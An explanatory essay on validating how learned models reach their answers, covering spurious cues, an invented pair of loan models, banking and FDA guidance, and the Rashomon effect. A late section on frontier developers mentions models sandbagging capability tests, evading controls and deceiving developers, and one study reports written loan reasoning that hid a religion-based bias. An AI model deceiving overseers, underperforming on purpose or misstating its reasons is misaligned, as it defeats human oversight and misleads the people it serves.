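# Validating the Reasoning of a Learned Model Rather Than Its Outputs

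## What it means to check a model's reasoning

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's debts take more than 40 per cent of income. In a learned model, a person writes only a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure. The procedure changes the parameters a little at a time until the formula's answers fit a collection of examples. People use such models to read X-rays, score loan applications, forecast the weather and write text. Testing whether a model's answers are right is fairly easy, but testing whether it reaches them in a way that a radiologist or a credit officer would accept is harder. The second test is separate because a model can be right on every available example for a reason unrelated to the problem.

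The most capable learned models are neural networks, which pass numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, which make up most of the network's parameters, then adds up the results and sends on a single number, its activation. The usual network design for text is the transformer, which lets each position in a passage draw on information from other positions. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and chat assistants are language models with further training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour, and that training produces billions of tangled weights that people cannot easily decipher. One therefore cannot check a trained network the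 way one checks a handwritten rule, by reading the code.

### Why right answers are weak evidence

The usual check is output validation, which compares a model's answers with known correct answers or real outcomes. Developers hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the held-back part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a spurious cue, because the held-back examples usually contain the same cue. A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no proper bearing on it. MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous by picking up an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. Such a model may miss the cancer when the mark is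 absent.

Ordinary training does nothing to steer a model away from such marks. A model learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets pictures and labels, but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that, in a given dataset, such a mark can predict the label better than the relevant features do. Many examples come from medicine. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists the use of chest drains to identify a collapsed lung, although the drain is the treatment and so appears after a doctor has made the diagnosis. It also lists a dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture perfectly.

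Testing a model on data from a new source helps, but it can miss shortcuts that also work in the new data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that several groups had reported as accurate at finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. The models scored well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The remaining performance was also suspect, because the models relied partly on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in the Spanish data too.

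### Two loan models

An invented example makes the gap exact. A bank has records of 1,000 past loans to people in two postcodes. The 600 borrowers in North had debt ratios (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) between 0.10 and 0.30, and 540 of them repaid. The 400 borrowers in South had ratios between 0.45 and 0.70, and 120 of them repaid. Write *d* for the debt ratio and *p* for the postcode, with *p* = 0 for North and *p* = 1 for South. Two models each compute a risk score and refuse anyone who scores above 0.4:

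- Model A: score = 1 × *d* + 0 × *p*
- Model B: score = 0 × *d* + 1 × *p*

Model A uses only the debts and Model B uses only the address, but they make the same decisions on the bank's records. Both approve all 600 people in North, of whom 540 repaid, and refuse all 400 in South, of whom 280 defaulted, so both are right 82 per cent of the time. Testing them on 200 held-back records would not distinguish them, because they agree on every record. Any blend of the form *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *p*, with *w* from 0 to 1, also gives the same 1,000 decisions, because every score in North is at most 0.30 and every score in South is at least 0.45. Researchers call this situation underspecification.

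The next year, new flats bring people with small debts to South, and a factory closure leaves some households in North with large debts. Suppose repayment depends on debt and not on address, so that in both places 90% of applicants with low debt ratios would repay and 30% of those with high ratios would.

| Applicants in the new year | Number | Would repay | Right decisions, Model A | Right decisions, Model B |
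|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, low debt ratio | 480 | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| South, high debt ratio | 320 | 96 | 224 | 224 |
| South, low debt ratio | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| North, high debt ratio | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 648 | 816 | 696 |

Model A's accuracy stays at about 82 per cent, while Model B's drops to about 70. Of the 200 people they disagree about, Model A is right on 160 and Model B on 40. A bank running Model B would notice the extra defaults in North, but it would never learn about the 90 good borrowers it turned away in South, because a refused loan has no repayment record.

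Process validation judges a model by how it reaches its answers as well as by whether they are correct. The trust it supports is called process-based assurance. Process validation could have told the two models apart before anyone built the flats. Testing both on a single made-up applicant, living in South with a debt ratio of 0.20, would have been enough to show the difference.

The bank could not skip the test and just look for suspicious correlations in its data, because a model may or may not learn to use them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained a language model that could call a search engine or run Python code. After training with a meaningless web-index tag in the factual questions, the model made many more needless searches on maths problems that carried the tag, an increase of 39.2 points on one set of school-level problems. After training with code-related tags in the maths problems,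 its needless use of Python on factual questions barely changed. The training data had the same imbalance in both cases, so only a check on the trained model could have told them apart.

Further training on outcomes does not necessarily improve a model's reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. When a judge was rewarded only for picking the preferred answer, its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but it recovered fewer of the reasons that human annotators had agreed on, and more of its correct verdicts rested on spurious reasons.

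### Four meanings of "reasoning"

People who ask about a model's reasoning may mean any of four things, and the same model can look sound in one sense and unsound in another.

They may mean how the output responds to the inputs, including which way and how far the score moves when an input changes. An examiner might check whether a higher debt ratio ever lowers the risk score in the loan models. Model A passes because each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds 0.1 to its score. Model B also passes, but only because the debt ratio has no effect on its score. Plotting scores against debt ratios for the 1,000 past borrowers makes Model B look even better, because its scores jump from 0 to 1 as the ratio rises. The jump happens because the postcode changes along with the ratio.

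In a stricter sense, checking a model's reasoning means testing causal dependence, or which factors change the answer when they alone are changed. Suppose the examiner takes an applicant from North with a ratio of 0.20 and changes only the postcode. Model A's score stays at 0.20, but Model B's rises from 0 to 1, turning an approval into a refusal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily standard explanation tools can obscure this kind of dependence. It examined two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. One version keeps the correlations in the data and the other breaks them. When a model was trained to predict death within five years without body mass index, the version that keeps correlations still credited body mass index with influence, because it is correlated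 with waist size and other inputs that the model did use. On real loan records, changing the inputs ranked highest by the correlation-breaking version cut applicants' predicted risk of default far more than following the other version's ranking. The version that keeps correlations can therefore mislead about what a model depends on, though Chen and colleagues found it more useful for questions about the world, such as which genes affect a drug response.

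"Reasoning" can also mean the computation inside the model. For the two loan formulas, the examiner can check this by reading two weights. Suppose the bank deletes the postcode column and trains a neural network on fifty other inputs, including the branch where each person applied. The network may reconstruct the postcode in a middle layer and use it to score people, and the examiner can't test for this by editing the postcode because it is no longer an input. The examiner has to check whether some pattern of activations tracks the postcode and whether the score depends on that pattern. Two networks can also give the same answer to every input but compute it differently, for example if one divides payments by income and the other looks up the answer in a memorised table. Researchers can sometimes trace such steps in full. OpenAI trained small language models with most weights forced to zero,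 and in one of them found the few connections that close a quotation in Python code by detecting which kind of quotation mark opened it and copying that kind to the end. Those connections still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed without them. These models are much smaller than frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

An examiner can also check the reasoning that a model puts into words. Many language models write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Suppose Model B came with a language model that told every refused applicant, "Your debts are too high for your income." That sentence would accurately describe all 400 past borrowers in South, but it would misstate the reason for the decision. So the examiner checks whether the stated reason is what changed the answer.

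Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and compared decisions on pairs of applications that were meant to differ in one respect. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about the applicant's religion shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions, and where the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Anyone who had read only the written reasons would have concluded that the debt ratio settled both cases. The effect is small, and another language model wrote the edits, which may have introduced other differences.

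### What it takes to match domain theory

Each of these checks yields a description of the model. Judging that description requires domain theory, which is a field's existing understanding of which factors matter, in which direction and by what mechanism. In lending, the ratio of debt payments to income matters, and a higher ratio means more risk. The mechanism is that a household with little left over each month cannot absorb a lost job or a large bill. Model B uses the wrong factor. A model whose risk score fell as debts rose would have the right factor but the wrong direction. A model that copied the outcome of the most similar past borrower might get the factor and direction roughly right but would still lack the mechanism. It would also have little basis for a prediction at a ratio of 0.90, which is higher than any in the records. Model A agrees with the mechanism without representing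 it, and a formula with two weights can do little more.

The demand that a model's reasoning be sound, and not only its outputs, is older than modern machine learning. *Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) describes it in system dynamics, a field that simulates complex systems with hand-written equations. A critic in that field can refute a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known causal relation, even if the model's output matches the observed data. Practitioners look for "right behavior for the right reasons", and they test a model's structure before its accuracy. Bank supervisors ask for something similar, which they call conceptual soundness.

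A neural network has no equations that an expert could check one by one, so Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, measure accuracy first and check the reasoning afterwards. For the second step, people who know the domain design test cases that a model can get right only if it has learned a particular rule. They tried this on a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners, where one condition was an age of at least 60 for women and 65 for men. Networks that scored 99.79 per cent on the ordinary test scored 63.24 per cent on the test of the age rule. Presumably most ineligible people in the ordinary data also failed some other condition, so the networks seldom needed the age. After retraining on data with a different mix of cases, the networks scored 97.66 per cent on the age rule and lost half a percentage point on the ordinary test. This is a form of process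 validation that uses only the model's answers and doesn't examine its internals. The experiment had the advantage of a domain whose rules its makers knew completely.

In real fields, deciding what counts as a proper reason takes expert judgement. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to healthy chest X-rays, then ran current diagnostic models on the results. Adding a single finding changed the predictions for all the other conditions tested. Fluid in the lungs should not make a hernia more likely, and a model that predicts this is probably responding to general signs of sickness. But a lung mass can reasonably raise the predicted chance of pneumonia, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer. Radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in a third to a half of the images where the generator had not been asked to add one,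 so some of the changed predictions may have been correct responses to what the images showed.

When a model's reasoning conflicts with accepted theory, sometimes the theory is wrong. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on standard scales, but those grades leave much of the pain in some groups of patients unexplained. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues) analysed data in which Black patients had severe pain 58 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for patients overall. An algorithm that predicted pain from the X-rays detected sources of pain within the knee that the standard grades miss. A reviewer who required the algorithm to agree with those grades would have marked it down for detecting these sources.

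When a model's reasoning conflicts with existing theory, often nobody can yet say which is wrong. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA, and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting networks, expected the model to rely on them. It relied mostly on the length of the fragments, which the literature had not tied to Alzheimer's. In a separate group of 25 people, a simple classifier using only fragment length ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for one using the chemical marks and 50 per cent for chance. With so few people, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 95 per cent. Goodfire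 accepts that fragment length may reflect either the disease or how the samples were collected. Finding out which requires laboratory work on the biology, and further inspection of the network cannot replace that work.

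## What validation rules ask about a model's logic

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that called for models to be conceptually sound. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number, stayed in place for fifteen years. It shows how far official practice went beyond checking outputs before learned models became common.

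### Conceptual soundness in the 2011 guidance

The OCC (2011) divided validation into three parts. Outcomes analysis is another name for output validation. Ongoing monitoring checks a model in use as markets and customers change. The evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the quality of the model's design and construction.

To assess a model's logic, a validator reads the developers' documents and evidence and judges whether the methods and inputs make sense. The OCC told banks to document the theory and logic behind a model and generally to support them with published research and sound industry practice. Developers had to compare their approach with alternative theories and test the model over a range of inputs, including extreme values. They also had to identify and justify any proxies, meaning data that stand in for something else. Validators needed the expertise to criticise the model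 and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The OCC called this combination "effective challenge". If a model's flaws were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject it.

The OCC also gave reasons not to rely on good results. A model's users may believe its risk is low simply because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. And when the economy is doing well, the available data may not show how the model behaves under stress, as was the case for the invented bank before the factory closed.

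A validator following this guidance would probably have caught Model B, because the bank would have had to explain why it used an address as a proxy for debt when it already had each applicant's debt ratio. The same validator might miss the fifty-input network that reconstructs the postcode from the branch where people applied. Its documents would list the inputs, the training data and the network's design, all of which might seem reasonable. They would not mention the reconstructed postcode, because nobody decided to include it. A validator who reviews design documents is examining the reasoning of the people who built the model. For a handwritten equation, that is nearly the same as examining the model's own reasoning, but for a trained network, the review can miss important reasoning that the model learned and nobody designed.

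### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

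The agencies kept conceptual soundness separate from outcomes analysis but loosened what assessing soundness involves. They write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for others. This makes sense because a trained network contains no written theory to compare with published research.

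Benchmarking is a weak substitute, though. The OCC listed it under ongoing monitoring in 2011, and the agencies now offer it as a way to assess conceptual soundness. If a validator compares only the outputs of the model and its benchmark, benchmarking is another form of output validation. Model B would have passed a benchmark against Model A on the bank's records. Two networks trained on the same records might also agree because both had learned the same spurious cue.

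Interpretability measures come closer to the purpose, since they are meant to describe what a model uses. But the agencies neither name a measure nor explain how to judge one. A bank could report either of the two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared and still follow the guidance, even though the two can give conflicting results for the same model.

The agencies also relaxed the procedure. In the 2011 text, they told banks to review each model at least once a year, and to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or under very tight constraints, until they had fixed it. Under the new text, the timing of reviews depends on the model and its purpose. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it monitors the model's limitations more closely and sets suitable controls.

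The guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A validator can therefore cite the guidance to support examining a model's internals, but it puts little direct pressure on a bank to allow this.

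A bank that buys a model may not get the code, data or methodology from the seller. The agencies still consider it sound practice to understand the model's conceptual soundness. Without these materials, the validator has to work from the seller's documents and from tests that change the inputs and record the outputs.

### Where the monotonicity requirement comes from

Neither the 2011 guidance nor its replacement requires monotonicity, though some papers on credit scoring imply that regulators do. Monotonicity means that raising a given input never lowers (or never raises) the output. In a loan model, for example, a higher debt ratio would never reduce the risk score. The 2011 text comes closest in its advice on sensitivity analysis, in which a validator makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the output moves within an expected range. The guidance doesn't specify a direction for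 any input, but a validator who expects risk to rise with debt, based on knowledge of lending, would notice if it fell.

Monotonicity is better described as an industry convention, and lenders have practical reasons for it. US law entitles people who are refused credit to be told the main reasons for the refusal. A lender that cites an applicant's debts will find that reason hard to defend if its own model would have scored the same person as riskier with smaller debts. Developers can rule this out by building the constraint into the model, which also gives them something definite to show a validator. Monotonicity is only a partial check on reasoning, since even Model B passes it.

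### Explainability and complexity in European banking

Euro-area supervisors have more leverage over some models, because a bank needs permission to use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. The European Central Bank, or ECB (2025), published a revised guide to these internal models in July 2025. The guide's new section on machine learning responded to an industry request for clarification, according to the ECB's questions and answers on the revision. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the section aims to ensure that models using machine learning are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide has since changed again, but the section remains, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models*.

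Under the complexity test, a bank that wanted to replace Model A with a fifty-input network would have to show that the network predicts defaults well enough to make up for being harder to explain. If the network were right 83 per cent of the time and Model A 82 per cent, the case for switching would be weak. The test discourages needless complexity, but a large gain in accuracy could come from a spurious cue or from modelling credit risk better. Validators have to rely on the explainability requirement to distinguish the two, and how well that works depends on whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

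European law also regulates the substance of the reasoning. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank's risk estimates to be plausible and intuitive, and to be based on the material drivers of the risk. The estimates must therefore agree with domain theory, at least about which factors matter. A similar rule in medicine could have counted against the knee-pain algorithm, because doctors who trusted the standard grades might not have found it intuitive.

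### Medicines, and tests for people

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a model credible when evidence supports trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The guidance covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. A company first states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

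The risk assessment combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being monitored in hospital. If the decision depends on the model alone, the model's influence is high, and a mistake could kill someone. The company would then need stronger evidence than if doctors also ran a laboratory test. That evidence includes the reasons for choosing the modelling approach, a description of the model's inputs and design, and its performance on separate test data. Much of the material about reasoning therefore concerns the developers' choices, as in the 2011 banking guidance. The draft doesn't generally require an explanation of the trained model's internal computation to establish credibility.

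Educational testing has a more direct version of process validation, applied to people. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published in 2014 by three American professional associations, treat validity as a property of an interpretation of test scores. One of their five sources of evidence is "response processes", or what test-takers do when they answer. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether people reason about the problems or apply a memorised routine that happens to work on those questions. Researchers can ask test-takers how they reached their answers, or record their eye movements and response times.

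Under the *Standards*, whether a test developer needs this evidence depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the scores. The same approach resolves many questions about learned models. Suppose the invented bank claims only that a score predicts default among applicants like its past borrowers. Outcomes can support that claim, and they do for Model B. If the bank claims instead that the score measures a household's ability to carry debt, it is making a claim about process and needs evidence that the score responds to debt. People often read a language model's high score on a mathematics or law exam as a sign of general ability, even though the only evidence is correct answers.

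### Generative AI and the banks

The April 2026 banking guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out the concerns themselves. The systems whose reasoning is hardest to check are therefore outside the only part of US bank guidance that names conceptual soundness as a component of validation.

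The OCC said in its April bulletin that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. In May the request was still only planned, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had meanwhile called for a review of whether the existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". By early December there was no public sign of the request.

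The OCC acted first, with instructions for its own examiners. *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework for evaluating how banks use super intelligence. The term comes from a recent executive order and covers what the government previously called artificial intelligence, so it includes a bank's customer-service chatbot. The OCC (2026) discloses that it used the technology to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed and approved the content.

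The OCC suggests that examiners classify a system's risk mainly by what could happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions might therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Higher risk may call for tighter limits on what the system can do, more human oversight and more independent validation.

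Matching scrutiny to risk is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, since strange reasoning in a drafting assistant usually does little damage. It helps less in finding out whether a high-risk system reasons well. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors in the framework's risk classification, with others such as reversibility and the effect on customers. According to the summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, with adjustments because the same prompt can produce different answers and an outside supplier may keep updating the model. The framework sets no enforceable standards.

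One control it suggests is to have a person review and approve an output before the bank acts on it. A loan officer who approved decisions after reading the model's written reasons would probably have missed the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found by comparing paired applications. The written reasons seldom mentioned religion, and an officer reviewing a single application has no pair to compare.

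In practice, supervisors' questions also lean towards security and control. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These are reported examples, and examiners may well ask other questions in private. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published its own questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

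### Frontier developers and state laws

The companies that build frontier systems work mostly under rules they wrote themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It usually names dangerous capabilities, describes tests for them, and sets out the protections that apply once a model reaches a given level. These tests show what a model can do under test conditions, but not why it refuses or complies.

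*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Among the criteria for treating risk, the lowest scores were for assurance processes, the methods a developer would use to show that a model with dangerous capabilities is nonetheless safe. One would expect evidence about a model's reasoning to appear in this part of a framework. The scores cover only what the companies had written down by late 2025, not their unpublished research, and developers revise these documents often.

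A safety case is a more demanding format. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the arguments an AI developer could make. The developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop it if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that it is trustworthy, meaning it would behave well even though it could do harm. The developer could also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility.

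These arguments need different amounts of process validation. An argument from incapability relies on tests of what the model can do, but it also assumes the model is not deliberately underperforming, which concerns its reasoning. An argument from control can hold even if the model has bad aims, provided the controls withstand its best efforts to get around them. An argument from trustworthiness depends most on process, because a model could behave well in every test for a reason that stops applying once it is in use. Its good behavior may depend on the test conditions, as the loan model's results depended on the old postcodes.

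California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how far it uses outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires a developer to explain a model's internal computation. California does require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might discover such deception by inspecting the model's internals, and some developers already include findings from such inspections in their release reports, but the law lets them choose the method.

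## When correct outputs are enough, and when they are not

Few of these rules require anyone to look inside a trained model, and some philosophers would defend leaving that out. People trust many things they cannot explain, including their own eyesight, because those things have worked before. We can partly calculate how far a record of right answers justifies that trust.

### How much a test can settle

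Suppose a bank describes each applicant by ten yes/no facts, such as whether the person has a job. These facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and a model is a rule that approves or refuses each combination. If the bank tests 500 combinations and every answer is right, 524 remain untested, and a rule could approve or refuse each of them. So 2⁵²⁴ different rules pass the test. For any untested combination, half of those rules approve the applicant and half refuse.

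The bank can still learn a good deal if it fixes the model first and then draws the test cases at random. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.6 per cent for 500 tests. Most of the 2⁵²⁴ rules are wrong on hundreds of combinations, and random testing would almost certainly have caught any given one.

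This bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Models A and B agreed on all 1,000 of the invented bank's past records, so among applicants of that kind they probably disagree less than 0.3 per cent of the time. The next year, after the new flats and the factory closure, they disagreed on 200 applicants out of 1,000. The bound also shrinks slowly. It takes about three million tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. These tests must be independent, so ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten tests.

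### Equally accurate models that differ

Training favours some rules that fit the data over others, but it usually leaves many candidates. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to one crime tell very different stories. Choosing five inputs out of 30 gives about 140,000 possible formulas, and many of them may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman sketched three such formulas with almost no inputs in common, so each implied that different inputs mattered. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

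Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who try to model how nature produced their data, since they could not tell which of the equally good models was the true one. He advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model, rather than to distrust accurate models.

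*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a textbook epidemic model to show that underspecification can arise even when the form of the model is exactly right. In the model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both pairs fit the early counts, but at the peak the first has about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second has under 5 per cent. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between them, but more precise counts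 from the same early weeks would not.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelated pictures are hard for this kind of network, but the wider spread also shows that how well a copy handled them depended largely on chance in training. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones.

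Their hospital experiment, which used a network that predicts acute kidney injury from patients' records, reveals more about reasoning. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients they are watching closely, so the timing of a test helps to predict injury even though it partly reflects hospital routine. The team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two copies of the network that differed only in their random seed responded very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary trial, a version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on the ordinary test.

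Text models had already shown a wider spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used grammar, while the others used something close to a list of the words in each sentence.

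Researchers have since shown that these results need qualifying, because some of the difference between copies is luck: any finite test set suits some copies better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this luck from real differences by training each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only about 0.21 with test-set luck removed. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its differences were mostly real.

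Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models grew more similar again late in training, while those of smaller ones never did, so greater size does not always increase disagreement between training runs. Models that make the same predictions can still base them on different inputs, as Models A and B do on the bank's old records. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. Training a frontier system fifty times would cost far too much, so any claim about how far these findings apply to such systems is an inference from smaller ones.

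The choice among equally accurate models can change the decision a person receives. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone refused a loan may fairly object if an equally accurate model would have approved it, and that such disagreements disproportionately affect minority groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies models that predict reoffending, points out that listing every equally accurate model is generally intractable, so a validator usually cannot compare them all.

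### A machine that looks up every answer

Even a test of every possible input would not establish how a system works. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine. Its programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly, which makes an enormous but finite list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it repeats the search with the whole exchange so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand.

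One objection to Block's machine is that it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects his argument and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process.

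Block was arguing about intelligence, whereas a validator usually cares about correctness. Within its hour the machine never gives a bad reply, so a buyer who wants only sensible replies would gain nothing by inspecting it. But the buyer would be wrong to treat those replies as evidence that the machine can work things out. Its list of replies runs out after the hour, and a list written last year has no good answers about this week's news. The buyer could predict both failures by knowing that the machine looks up its replies, but not from the replies alone.

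No real system could store that list, so a language model that answers millions of new questions must be doing something more general. It could still rely partly on stored answers, and Block suggested that a much smaller list plus some conversational tricks might do as well as most people.

The language model Centaur shows how a model can closely match people's choices while using a different process. Its developers trained it on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Centaur often still matched people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People normally learn from the instructions what they are choosing between, so Centaur was presumably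 relying on some other pattern. It may still be a useful predictor, but its accuracy is poor evidence about how people decide.

### The case for trusting a track record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to follow every step before believing a result, they would have to give up simulation. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates reliabilism with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable.

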